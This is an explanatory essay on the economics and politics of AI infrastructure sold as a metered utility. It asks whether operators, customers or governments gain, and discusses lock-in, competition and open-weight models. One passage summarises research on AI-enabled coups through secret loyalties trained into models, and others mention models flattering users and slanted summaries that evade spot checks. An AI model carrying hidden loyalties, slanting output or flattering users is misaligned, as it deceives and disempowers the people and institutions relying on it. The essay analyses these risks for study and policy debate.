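# Who gains when machine cognition is sold as a utility: control of AI infrastructure and the concentration of power

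## What it means to sell machine cognition as a utility

AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, cloud services and general-purpose models on which other people's AI products run. Most organisations that use AI own very little of it. Banks, hospitals and ministries rent what they need from operators, the companies that own or run AI infrastructure and sell access to it. Customers usually pay by the amount they use, and some operators compare this to supplying electricity or water. People disagree about whether the gains go to the operators, their customers, or the governments that can give the operators orders.

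### What the customer buys

A benefits ministry might want a short summary of every letter it receives. Its software sends the text of each letter over the internet to an operator, with instructions and a key that identifies the ministry's account. The operator's system checks the key and passes the text to a model in a data centre. In a March 2026 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a trained model as "really just a file of numbers" that takes a question and returns a response (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). Training, the process of making that file, occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Inference, which is using the file to answer a question, takes very little chip time by comparison. The chips run the ministry's text through the numbers and generate a summary piece by piece, which the operator sends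 back, often within seconds.

Operators meter the use of language models by counting tokens, which are small units of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. They commonly charge more for the tokens a model generates than for those a customer sends. Bigger models cost more per token. Many models also generate intermediate reasoning before the answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

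Suppose the operator charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (both prices are invented). Each letter with its instructions takes 3,000 input tokens, and the model generates 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token summary. The ministry pays 0.6 cents for input and 2 cents for output per letter, or $26,000 for a million letters. If the operator then updates the model and it generates three times as much reasoning, the bill rises to $56,000, even though the prices and the length of the summaries haven't changed.

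A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whoever supplies it, but tokens differ from model to model, both in how much text they cover and in how good the resulting work is. Greenberger (1964) described a version of this problem in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an essay for The Atlantic. He noted that electricity is a fairly uniform product that flows without guidance from the consumer, while the user steers a computation as it runs. A buyer comparing operators therefore has to compare the cost of a finished job at a given quality, because the price per token is a poor guide.

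The ministry can instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can run without asking the maker's permission for each use, and run it on its own machines. It would still have to pay for chips and power, but not for each token. It would also no longer depend on a key that the operator can cancel, ending the service at once. The operator has no comparable control over a file already on the ministry's disk.

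### The four layers, and who is in them

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the supply of AI into four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications.

*The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) highlights Nvidia, TSMC and ASML at the bottom of the stack. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits. AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon also design AI chips.

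The cloud layer is the computational infrastructure that hosts data, models and applications, as Sitaraman described it in a statement to the US Senate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers. Together they took about three-fifths of a $168 billion market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba come next.

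OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American companies in the model layer, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Applications, the layer people see, include chatbots such as ChatGPT, office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, and the products of thousands of smaller firms whose software sends requests to another company's model.

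Few of the large companies stay inside one layer:

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPUs) | Google Cloud | Gemini | Gemini app, Search |
| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium, Inferentia) | AWS | Its own, and other makers' | Alexa |
| Microsoft | Designs some of its own | Azure | Its own, and OpenAI's | Copilot |
| OpenAI | Has an inference chip in development | In Synergy's top 20 | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
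| Anthropic | Uses other companies' | In Synergy's top 10 | Claude | Claude app |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Relies heavily on Nvidia | In Synergy's top 10 | Grok | Grok app |
| Nvidia | Leading supplier | Sells to most cloud companies | Its own open-weight models | Few |

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its in-house chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says Google divides this capacity among its own model development, other internal uses, and outside cloud customers. The same page mentions reports that Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

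Companies are also moving in the other direction. Anthropic and SpaceX first entered Synergy's top ten cloud companies in late 2026. Nvidia has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main site where developers download open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chip users separately from owners because a company can use chips it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. The ministry's supplier often rents from another operator too, so a company the ministry has never dealt with can affect it by raising prices or refusing service.

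### From the computer utility to intelligence on a meter

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suggested at MIT's centennial in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. Each subscriber would pay "only for the capacity he actually uses" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative*, 2011), and some might sell services to other subscribers, much as companies that build applications on AI models do today.

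McCarthy's immediate concern was time-sharing, a narrower idea than the quotation suggests. Time-sharing lets many people use one large computer at once, each as though they had it to themselves. At the time, users usually handed in a deck of punched cards and waited hours or days for the output. In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*, McCarthy (1983) admitted that his 1961 paper had offered no argument for commercial on-line use, and that he had expected time-sharing to dominate by 1965. Undergraduate computing at Stanford, his own university, did not switch until 1976. By 1983, personal computers were giving many users a reason to buy a machine instead of renting a share of one.

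*The History of the Grid* (2022) follows the idea through a 1966 book by Parkhill and a 1969 forecast by Kleinrock, who expected "computer utilities" to serve homes and offices across the United States. Greenberger was more interested in who would own them. He pointed out that computation can't be stored, so a supplier has to build for the busiest hour and leave equipment idle at other times. He saw this and the cost of programming as possible reasons for a regulated monopoly, and the stimulus of competition as a reason against one. If the business stayed private, he thought one or two giant firms would probably dominate it.

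Cloud computing later put utility-style billing into practice. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* (2020) quotes one academic definition in which "utility computing" means only a cloud service that the public can buy on a pay-as-you-go basis. The article traces the vocabulary to hardware vendors and warns that simply relying on the utility comparison can hide what is distinctive about the cloud.

Altman applied the comparison to intelligence itself on 11 March 2026, at a Washington event described on BlackRock's page *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026). His interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out. In Rev's transcript, Altman predicts that every model provider's business will "look like selling tokens". He then describes a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water", with OpenAI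 metering what each customer uses and charging for it.

He was arguing for building enough data centres to flood the market with capacity. If capacity runs short, he said, OpenAI can't meet demand, or the price climbs until rich people get most of the supply, or society rations it by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, also expect scarcity to push suppliers towards tiered prices and restricted access, but they doubt that building more will solve the problem, because energy is scarce too. They want the law to protect access as a civil interest.

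McCarthy and Altman used "utility" in different senses. McCarthy said *public* utility, and his model was the American telephone system, a monopoly under government regulation. Altman was describing a way of charging. Elsewhere in the interview he said that society should set the rules for AI through the democratic process, so it would be unfair to read him as wanting a utility's income without its duties, but metered billing does not by itself oblige a company to serve anyone.

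### What makes a business a utility

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists common features of utilities in the legal sense. They are inputs to a wide variety of other activities, they tend to be services rather than goods, and something about them limits competition. Sitaraman adds that lawmakers reasoned by family resemblance rather than by a mechanical test, and at various times included grain elevators, wharves and even blacksmiths who shod horses.

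AI meets the first condition fairly easily, since the same model can summarise letters, write software and answer customers. The second needs more care. Services matter here because a buyer can't trade them. A factory can stockpile coal, or buy it from another factory that has too much, but the ministry can't lay in a stock of next year's summaries, and that gives the provider a kind of power. This holds for a model behind an operator's key. It holds much less well for an open-weight model, which behaves more like a good: people can copy it, keep it and pass it on. (The chips to run it remain scarce either way.)

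The third condition is where most of the argument lies, and it needs some vocabulary from economics.

- A **natural monopoly** is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can. Water is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would cost a great deal and add little.
- **Market power** is the ability to hold price above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing the trade.
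- **Switching cost** is what a customer must spend in money, time and lost work to change supplier. The ministry would have to rewrite instructions that it had tuned to one model, test the new summaries against the old ones, and get fresh security approval.

Companies can have market power without a natural monopoly. Five operators could compete hard for new customers and still overcharge their existing ones if switching costs are high enough. Sitaraman calls this a functional monopoly. He also lists network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and cases where suppliers must connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

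Common carriage, the best-known legal response to this kind of power, is a duty to serve all customers on fair and equal terms. A railway under that duty can't refuse one farmer's grain to favour another's. A legislature, regulator or court has to impose such a duty on AI providers, because calling AI a utility does not create one.

### Three kinds of gain, and three answers

"Gain" can mean at least three things here. The first is profit. The second is leverage over other businesses, which is the ability to change what they do by changing the terms on which they get something they need. The third is leverage over public decisions, which is the ability to change what governments and voters decide. These gains often occur together, but a company can have one without the others.

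Nvidia reported a net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to secwatch.observer's summary, its outlook for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China. The summary gives no reason, but Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Beijing has discouraged some purchases. Despite its profits, Nvidia does not have free access to the Chinese market. OpenAI was closer to the reverse case in early 2026. Altman said that it was spending heavily on infrastructure ahead of revenue, and that companies in India pressed him to reserve capacity for them before he left the room. His account is flattering to OpenAI, but a supplier that has to choose whom to serve has leverage over its customers whether or not it is making money.

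Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the operators gain. In their account, monopoly and oligopoly in AI distort markets and help concentrate private power in a few hands.

The second answer is that the customers gain. CCIA's *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) claims that established firms and start-ups compete intensely at every layer. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Falling costs lend it some support. Altman said the cost of solving the same hard problem fell about a thousandfold in roughly sixteen months. But lower costs for the operator only help the ministry if competition forces the operator to pass the savings on.

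Governments are the third group to gain. A few large operators with data centres in known places are easier to license, inspect and command than millions of separate computer owners, and a state that can direct those operators gains leverage without having to build it.

These answers can all be partly right. Customers might get cheap tokens while operators gain a hold over the firms that resell them and a government gains a hold over the operators. The main points on which they part are:

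- Whether supply stays in few hands, or cheaper chips and open-weight models keep bringing in new suppliers.
- How much it costs a customer to leave once it has built its work around one operator.
- Whether owning the model or the data centre gives an operator control over the businesses that run on it, or only a fee from them.
- Who decides when an operator cuts a customer off: the operator, a court, or a government.
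- Whether a company that supplies answers to millions of people can shift what they believe and how they vote.
- Whether utility law can hold the operators to fair terms, or would protect them from new rivals.

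## The case that the operators gain

Altman predicted that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", in the words that Gizmodo reported. Those who think the operators gain worry less about the meter than about "from us". Their argument goes from dependence to power in five steps:

1. Machine cognition becomes an input to most work.
2. A few companies supply it.
3. Customers can't easily leave.
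4. The operator has discretion over price, access, priority and content.
5. That discretion changes what customers do even if the operator never uses it, because they anticipate that it might.

Few of the people who make this case lay out all five, but most of them rely on several.

### What each step requires

The first step requires more than wide use. Nearly every office uses a spell-checker, but the makers of spell-checkers gain very little power from this because offices could carry on without one. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, gives a better test. A technology becomes infrastructure when people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. The benefits ministry would meet this test once it had moved its letter-readers to other jobs. Schneier and Sanders (2026),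 in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, compare AI to the steam engine, since both let people do work outside their own bodies at scale. They expect the change to take years if not decades, so for most organisations the first step is still a forecast.

The second step requires a barrier to new suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a loop in which computing capacity makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more capacity. He also points out that several models may run on one company's cloud or chips, so customers can have less choice than a list of models suggests.

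The third step requires customers to be locked in, meaning that the expense and effort of switching outweigh the benefit of a rival's better offer. The ministry would face retesting and security checks, and Marciniak also counts the data and staff skills that a customer has adapted to one supplier as barriers to switching. Customers are much harder to hold if they multi-home, which means using several suppliers at once.

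In the fourth step, access means who gets and keeps an account, priority means whose requests run first when chips are short, and content means what the model will produce and how it phrases it. Marciniak notes that a provider's terms of service can determine what research customers may do, how long the provider keeps their data, and when it suspends them. He calls this private governance when the decisions matter socially and the people affected can't easily negotiate them. Herrera uses the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which is the capacity to shape the framework in which others act, as opposed to influence over a particular decision. For instance, an operator that retires an old model changes the plans of every firm that built on it without having to bargain with any of them.

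### Power that nobody has to use

The fifth step draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to take the other's interests into account. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he restated the idea in terms of control, saying that interference dominates people when they don't control it themselves.

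Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, so anyone who defines freedom as the absence of interference has to call the slave free. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master stays in a good mood. The slave therefore has good reason to flatter him and avoid awkward requests.

Suppose an official at the benefits ministry is drafting advice in favour of stricter rules for data centres. The official knows that the ministry's contract with the operator is up for renewal in the spring and that capacity is tight, and so softens the advice, even though nobody at the operator has made a threat and perhaps nobody ever would.

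Pettit's definition concerns the ministry's position, so it would cover the ministry even if the official had changed nothing. The fifth step is a claim about behaviour, so it also requires customers to know about the discretion, believe that the operator would notice and mind what they did, and have a lot to lose. It depends on the third step too, because a shopkeeper who can turn a customer away on a whim doesn't dominate anyone in a town with ten other shops.

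This part of the argument is hard to test because unused power leaves few records. An article in The Nation claims that the big cloud companies know they can use society's dependence on them to dictate policy, but this claim about what executives know needs evidence of what they or their customers did. Researchers could compare agencies that rely on a single operator with similar agencies that use two, to see whether the first group says less about rules the operator dislikes.

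Marciniak's four conditions are easier to observe. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. The last two are close to Pettit's idea of control, although Marciniak argues from European rights law.

### How cognition differs from electricity

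Electricity has met the first three conditions in most rich countries for decades, yet few people feel that the power company runs their lives. This is partly because regulators limit what the company can charge and whom it can refuse, and partly because of what it sells. An operator of AI infrastructure can do at least four things that a power company can't, or can do only crudely.

The operator of an AI service can read its customers' requests. An electricity company may be able to tell from a smart meter when a household is awake, but not what anyone there is writing. When a ministry uses a model to process letters, the operator receives the full text of each letter, along with instructions that show what the ministry is looking for. A contract can forbid the operator's staff to read this material, but the ministry has to trust the operator to comply unless the text is also protected technically.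 Some chips can do this by keeping the text encrypted in memory while the model works on it.

Operators can also shape a chatbot's answers. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) describes at least five layers at which a chatbot's owner or another party can influence what it produces, beginning with the choice of training data. For example, major models flatter their users and sound confident without good grounds, which Schneier and Sanders attribute to developers choosing to train models that please people. This is evidence that commercial motives affect answers, but not that anyone has slanted them for political ends.

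Slanting would be hard to catch, though. Say the model leaves out an important complaint in one letter out of every thousand, and the ministry checks 200 randomly chosen summaries against the originals. The chance that its sample contains even one bad summary is about 18%. Across a million letters, the summaries would omit a thousand important complaints. The ministry could check more, but it pays for the model so that its staff don't have to read the letters.

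An AI operator can easily treat each customer differently. A power company sends much the same current to every house on a street, but every request to an AI operator comes with the customer's key, so the operator can give one account a slower queue, a weaker model or a higher price just by changing settings. Most of this is ordinary business, like bulk discounts and free trials. It becomes more worrying when the operator also reads the requests, because a seller who knows what each job is worth to the buyer can charge accordingly.

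Finally, the operator can compete with its own customers. A company whose model drafts contracts for a legal-software firm already has most of what it needs to sell contract drafting itself, whereas a power company doesn't learn to bake by supplying a bakery with electricity. The AI company could then refuse the firm access to its model or overcharge for it. Economists call this foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market by controlling an input they need.

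Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, believe that operators stand to gain most by taking over their customers' markets. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year, and the market for enterprise software alone is about twice that. Schneier and Sanders also name software development, creative design, management and legal services as targets. The danger varies a lot between customers. A start-up selling a thin layer of software over someone else's model is badly exposed, while a ministry that awards benefits has the legal authority to do so, which no operator can acquire by improving its model.

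### The structural critique

Two groups of writers argue that the operators gain, and they have quite different fears. The structural critics think ordinary corporate power is the main problem. In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. They write that researchers found around 2012 that more data and computing power gave better results, and that the companies that already had plenty of both moved quickly to build on that advantage. They think cloud companies profit from other firms' dependence on AI, and that the largest technology companies benefit from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints.

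The AI Now Institute also says that its argument holds whether or not the technology works well. The five steps, by contrast, begin with AI becoming good enough to depend on. A claimant whose benefits office uses a bad model suffers from it and can't opt out. But in the past systems the institute documents, power gathered among the organisations that deployed them, such as employers and immigration authorities, which are often the operators' customers. So some of the institute's best evidence is about customers gaining power over workers and claimants, while the operator collects a fee.

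Schneier and Sanders stress that little of this follows from the technology. An AI assistant might give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers might give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four other doctors. They think market incentives decide which happens. As an alternative, they point to Apertus, a model Swiss public institutions trained on existing public computers.

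Schneier and Sanders give two examples of political power. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Schneier and Sanders also describe campaign groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spending millions in a New York congressional primary, on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety.

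However, neither case depended on anyone needing a model. Railways, oil companies and property developers have all used money and lawyers in the same way. The operators may therefore gain leverage over public decisions simply by being rich, even if every customer could switch supplier. That leverage would shrink if competition wiped out their profits or investors stopped covering their losses.

Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, a November 2026 essay for Prospect, compares data centres with railways. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railway building took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman says the railway boom concentrated wealth in a few hands, and the wealthy then bribed politicians to overlook their monopolies.

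Railway owners could also make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to put the tracks. Zuckerman expects AI companies to have a similar "hidden influence over our choices" as people come to rely on AI for information. This influence would be harder to see than the railway owners', since a farmer could at least see where the tracks went.

### When owners stop needing people

The other group fears that AI could free rulers and owners from needing other people's cooperation, which it considers much worse than monopoly. It argues that they have always needed many people to cooperate with them. A dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders, and workers who produce something to tax. A factory owner needs staff. Any one of these people can usually be replaced, but if enough refuse, the coup or the factory stops. AI systems that could do all this work would remove that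 check, even if no law changed and nobody planned it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways to seize power deliberately using AI. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that other institutions later adopt. Or the leaders of a company or government project could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design before anyone else caught up. The second and third routes could put an operator's executives in charge of a country. All three assume AI that is far more dependable than it needs to be for routine tasks such as summarising letters.

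Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a future economy with a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or mineral income rather than taxes on its people's work. Such governments have less reason to pay for schools, because little of their revenue comes from educated citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job a person can, to give companies and governments everywhere the same incentive, without anyone having to conspire. AI developers would become a "horizontal layer of the economy", collecting a charge on nearly everything, while also trying to take over their customers' industries.

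Their own evidence shows that the incentive doesn't determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand live births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did even better, with a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

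Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and that Gulf rulers built welfare states because they feared revolt. They expect AI surveillance and drones to make rulers fear revolt much less. Their answer is fairly convincing for autocracies, if the technology works as they expect. Norway looks like a serious counterexample for established democracies, and Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse.

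Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the same worry to the economy, culture and politics. They argue that institutions have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and that as AI replaces people in one area, it weakens their influence in the others, until the loss is effectively irreversible. This fits awkwardly with the case that the operators gain, because the humanity being disempowered includes the operators' owners. For example, a chief executive who has to hand decisions to AI because competitors have done so loses control even while making more profit.

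In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe, where every feedback loop makes matters worse and people never organise meaningful opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so a serious conflict could come well before AI can replace them. That seems right, and the fight over data centres may be an early example. His argument leaves open who would win such a conflict. If the loss-of-cooperation argument is correct, resistance works best while employers and armies still need people, and gets weaker every year after that.

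Excellent open-weight models would undermine this argument but not the five steps. If such models were free to download, no operator could extract concessions from customers by threatening to cut them off. Employers could still use the models to replace their staff, and the staff would lose their bargaining power. Competition between operators might even speed this up by making AI labour cheaper.

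### Which steps could fail

If someone gave each of the five steps a four-in-five chance and treated them as independent, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time. That is too harsh, because the steps don't all have to hold. Scarce suppliers and high switching costs are partly alternatives: either can give an operator some power over a customer. If only one of the two is needed, the figure rises to about a half. The fifth step is unnecessary for anyone worried about actual price rises or actual cut-offs, and without it the figure is about three in five. (The four-in-five is invented, so only the differences mean anything.)

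The steps also affect one another. The more work an organisation builds around a model, the harder that model is to leave, so success at the first step strengthens the third. But that success also attracts new suppliers and regulators, which weakens the second and fourth.

Competition or regulation would weaken the argument most. If customers had many suppliers and could easily switch between them, an operator's discretion would give it little power, whatever its terms of service allowed. A law that fixed prices and guaranteed access would remove much of that discretion, even from a monopolist, though a law guaranteeing unslanted answers would be harder to write. If AI turned out to be useful only in some jobs, operators could still have a great deal of power over those industries, but not over society as a whole.

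### Staff, shareholders, courts and rivals

People inside and outside an operator limit what it can do. Engineers can refuse orders or leak them, shareholders can sack executives, courts can impose penalties, and rivals can take the customers. But they can control an operator without giving its customers any say. For example, shareholders can insist that a company raise its prices, which leaves a ministry that buys from it paying more.

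Staff are probably a better check today than they will be later. Drago and Laine treat Silicon Valley's high pay and free meals as a sign of how badly companies have needed their engineers, but add that this was truer before AI learned to program. They expect firms to stop entry-level hiring first and then lay off increasingly senior staff. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would also need only a few insiders.

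Shareholders would object to an executive who turned away good customers for political reasons, but they have much less reason to object to profitable foreclosure. Some also have little power to stop an executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares with extra votes have long given him a majority of the vote.

Courts can act against a company's wishes, and the AI Now Institute is encouraged by the ruling that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But the US government filed that case in 2020 and won it in 2024, and four years is a long time for a small firm to wait for relief. In June 2025 the institute also counted the case against Meta as a legal win, but a judge ruled for Meta that November. Courts can also act only on conduct that somebody has noticed, so they offer poor protection against slightly slanted summaries.

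Rivals are the one check on operators that customers can use without permission. Schneier and Sanders call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies society's greatest existential risk, but they concede that demand for central computing may fall as people run smaller models on their own machines. They compare the present boom to the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s. A crash might not give customers more choice, though. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could use a railway-style bust to absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

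## The case that customers gain

Those who think customers gain expect renting machine cognition to work like renting hotel rooms or lorries. Renting these doesn't put people under the power of hotel and lorry companies, because customers can usually find much the same thing elsewhere. If several operators sell nearly interchangeable tokens, each has to match the others' prices, so customers' bills fall as operators' costs fall.

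### Two suppliers and one price

Suppose operators A and B can each summarise a million letters for $10,000 in chip time and power. The ministry and 99 similar offices each have a million letters, and they think the two services are equally good. Both operators charge $26,000. Each operator has 50 customers and makes a profit of $16,000 on each, or $800,000 in total.

A then cuts its price to $25,000. All 100 offices move to A, which now earns $1.5 million while B earns nothing. B can win them all back by charging $24,000, which would earn it $1.4 million. Each further cut is worthwhile for the same reason until the price reaches $10,000, below which a supplier would lose money on every customer. So the offices pay the same price with two suppliers as they would with fifty. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1883.

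AI products are rarely this similar. If A's summaries were more reliable and saved each office $5,000 on checking them, A could charge almost $15,000 while B charged $10,000. A would keep the value of its advantage, but no more. If half the offices preferred A's model and half B's, both operators could charge more than cost.

Limited capacity changes the result much more. Suppose each operator has enough chips for only 60 offices. If B charges $10,000, it fills up, and the other 40 offices have to buy from A or pay staff $30,000 to read the letters. A can then charge nearly $30,000 and earn almost $800,000, which gives B a reason to raise its own price. So when chips are short, two operators with identical products can both charge far more than cost without any agreement between them. Altman's call to flood the market with capacity is therefore not only self-serving, since building too many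 data centres would benefit the ministry at the expense of the operators' shareholders.

The $10,000 also leaves out the cost of training the model. An operator that charges only for chip time and power never earns that money back, so a price war could end with one operator giving up and the other charging what it likes. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI developers have to put every dollar into the next training run, because rivals catch up if they stop to collect their profits. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. The essay compares the developers to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but had to be rescued by 1980, while hospitals went on buying scanners from other companies.

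### The threat of a new supplier

Even a single supplier may have to behave well if another company could easily replace it. Baumol (1982) presented a theory of this, developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig, in *Contestable Markets*. They call a market contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry is free in their sense if a newcomer can use the same techniques as the existing supplier, customers think its product is just as good, and it can plan using the prices it sees before it enters. Such entry can still be expensive. Exit costs nothing if the newcomer can recover whatever it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear.

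If one coach company serves a route and makes unusually high profits, a rival with spare coaches can start a service, charge slightly less, fill its seats, and send the coaches elsewhere as soon as the first company cuts its fares. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The first company can prevent it only by charging no more than its costs, including a normal return on its investment. Baumol shows that in a contestable market with two or more sellers, the price must equal marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer.

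Newcomers can't easily enter and leave the business of training the most capable models without losing money. A developer that changes its mind can't recover what it spent on a training run. An operator can sell a data centre, but the chips inside lose value quickly as better ones appear. Established operators can also change their prices in an afternoon, long before a newcomer has covered its costs. Customers could reduce that last risk by signing long contracts with the newcomer before it builds anything.

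Running open-weight models for other people comes much closer. A new company can download the model, rent chips by the hour, and stop renting if the price of its service falls too far. It doesn't have to pay for a training run, or sell a building if it quits. But it has to rent the chips from a cloud company, and the largest cloud companies also sell access to models.

Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and admitted that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. He also proved that when demand is growing and large plants cost less per unit than small ones, an early supplier may be unable to find any prices that keep out a latecomer. The latecomer can build one big plant while the first supplier is still extending an old one, and this can happen even when the second plant wastes resources. If data centres follow this pattern, customers will get low prices and investors will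 have paid for many duplicate facilities.

### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus's reasoning starts with a firm that discovers a cheaper way to make something. The firm gets the whole saving if it keeps charging the old price, while its customers get it if competition forces the firm to cut the price by the full amount. Most cases fall in between, and the firm's share shrinks as others copy the method or find a better one. Nordhaus applied this model to productivity and profits in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had been keeping a large part of the savings, profits should have been much higher, given how fast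 productivity grew. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first, and judged that this share then fell by about 20% a year.

If the saving itself lasts forever, the innovator's share of its total value is:

initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + rate of decline)

The discount rate is how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later. A rate of 9% gives 7% × 9 ÷ 29, which is Nordhaus's 2.2%.

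The formula can also be used with assumptions more favorable to AI operators. If they kept half of the initial saving, their share of the total value would be about 16%. If rivals also took four times as long to catch up, so that the portion of the saving operators kept fell by only 5% a year, their share of the total would be about 32%, still leaving most of the value to customers.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and a whole economy, and some innovators did far better than average. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit was 56% of its revenue, though this can't be compared directly with the 2.2% because the chips may be worth much more to customers than they pay for them. A small share can also be a large sum. If AI were worth $5 trillion a year to its users, 2.2% of that would be $110 billion. And the estimate covers only profit, not any leverage innovators gained over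 other businesses or over governments.

The customer that pays the operator may not keep the gain either. If every law firm uses AI to draft contracts, competition between the firms will probably pass much of the saving to their clients. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist, which can charge firms for access and for each use. High access fees keep new firms out, while high usage fees raise firms' prices. If the government caps only one fee, the monopolist makes up for it with the other. In some versions of the model, workers displaced by AI lose when AI is cheap and lose again if the monopolist raises its price, so the ministry could save money on its letters while the people who used to read them end up poorer.

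Governments might want to tax the operators to compensate those workers. But Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, points out that opening concentrated AI markets to competition may be fairer but leaves less profit for the state to collect. He doesn't treat this as a reason to favour monopoly, since concentration also brings lock-in and exclusion.

### What a free model does to the price

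Open-weight models give customers an alternative that no operator can take away. Suppose the ministry could run one on rented chips for $10,000, plus $4,000 in staff time. If A's own model is better and saves $5,000 in checking, the ministry should be willing to pay A up to $19,000. If the ministry already uses A and switching would cost $6,000, A could charge up to $25,000 for the first year. In general, an operator can charge no more than the cost of running the open-weight model, plus the value of its own model's advantages, plus the cost of switching. The ministry benefits from this limit as long as it could use the open-weight model, even if it never does.

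An operator's power to forbid uses is limited for the same reason. If A's terms of service ban some kind of lawful research, a university can do the research with a model on its own machines. The university then loses only the difference in quality between the two models, which may be small. Several hosting companies can also sell access to the same open-weight model, and their services are about as close to identical as AI products get.

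The limit is tighter for some jobs than for others. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones. That gap hardly matters for summarising letters, but it could matter a great deal to a bank that has to find flaws in its software before criminals do.

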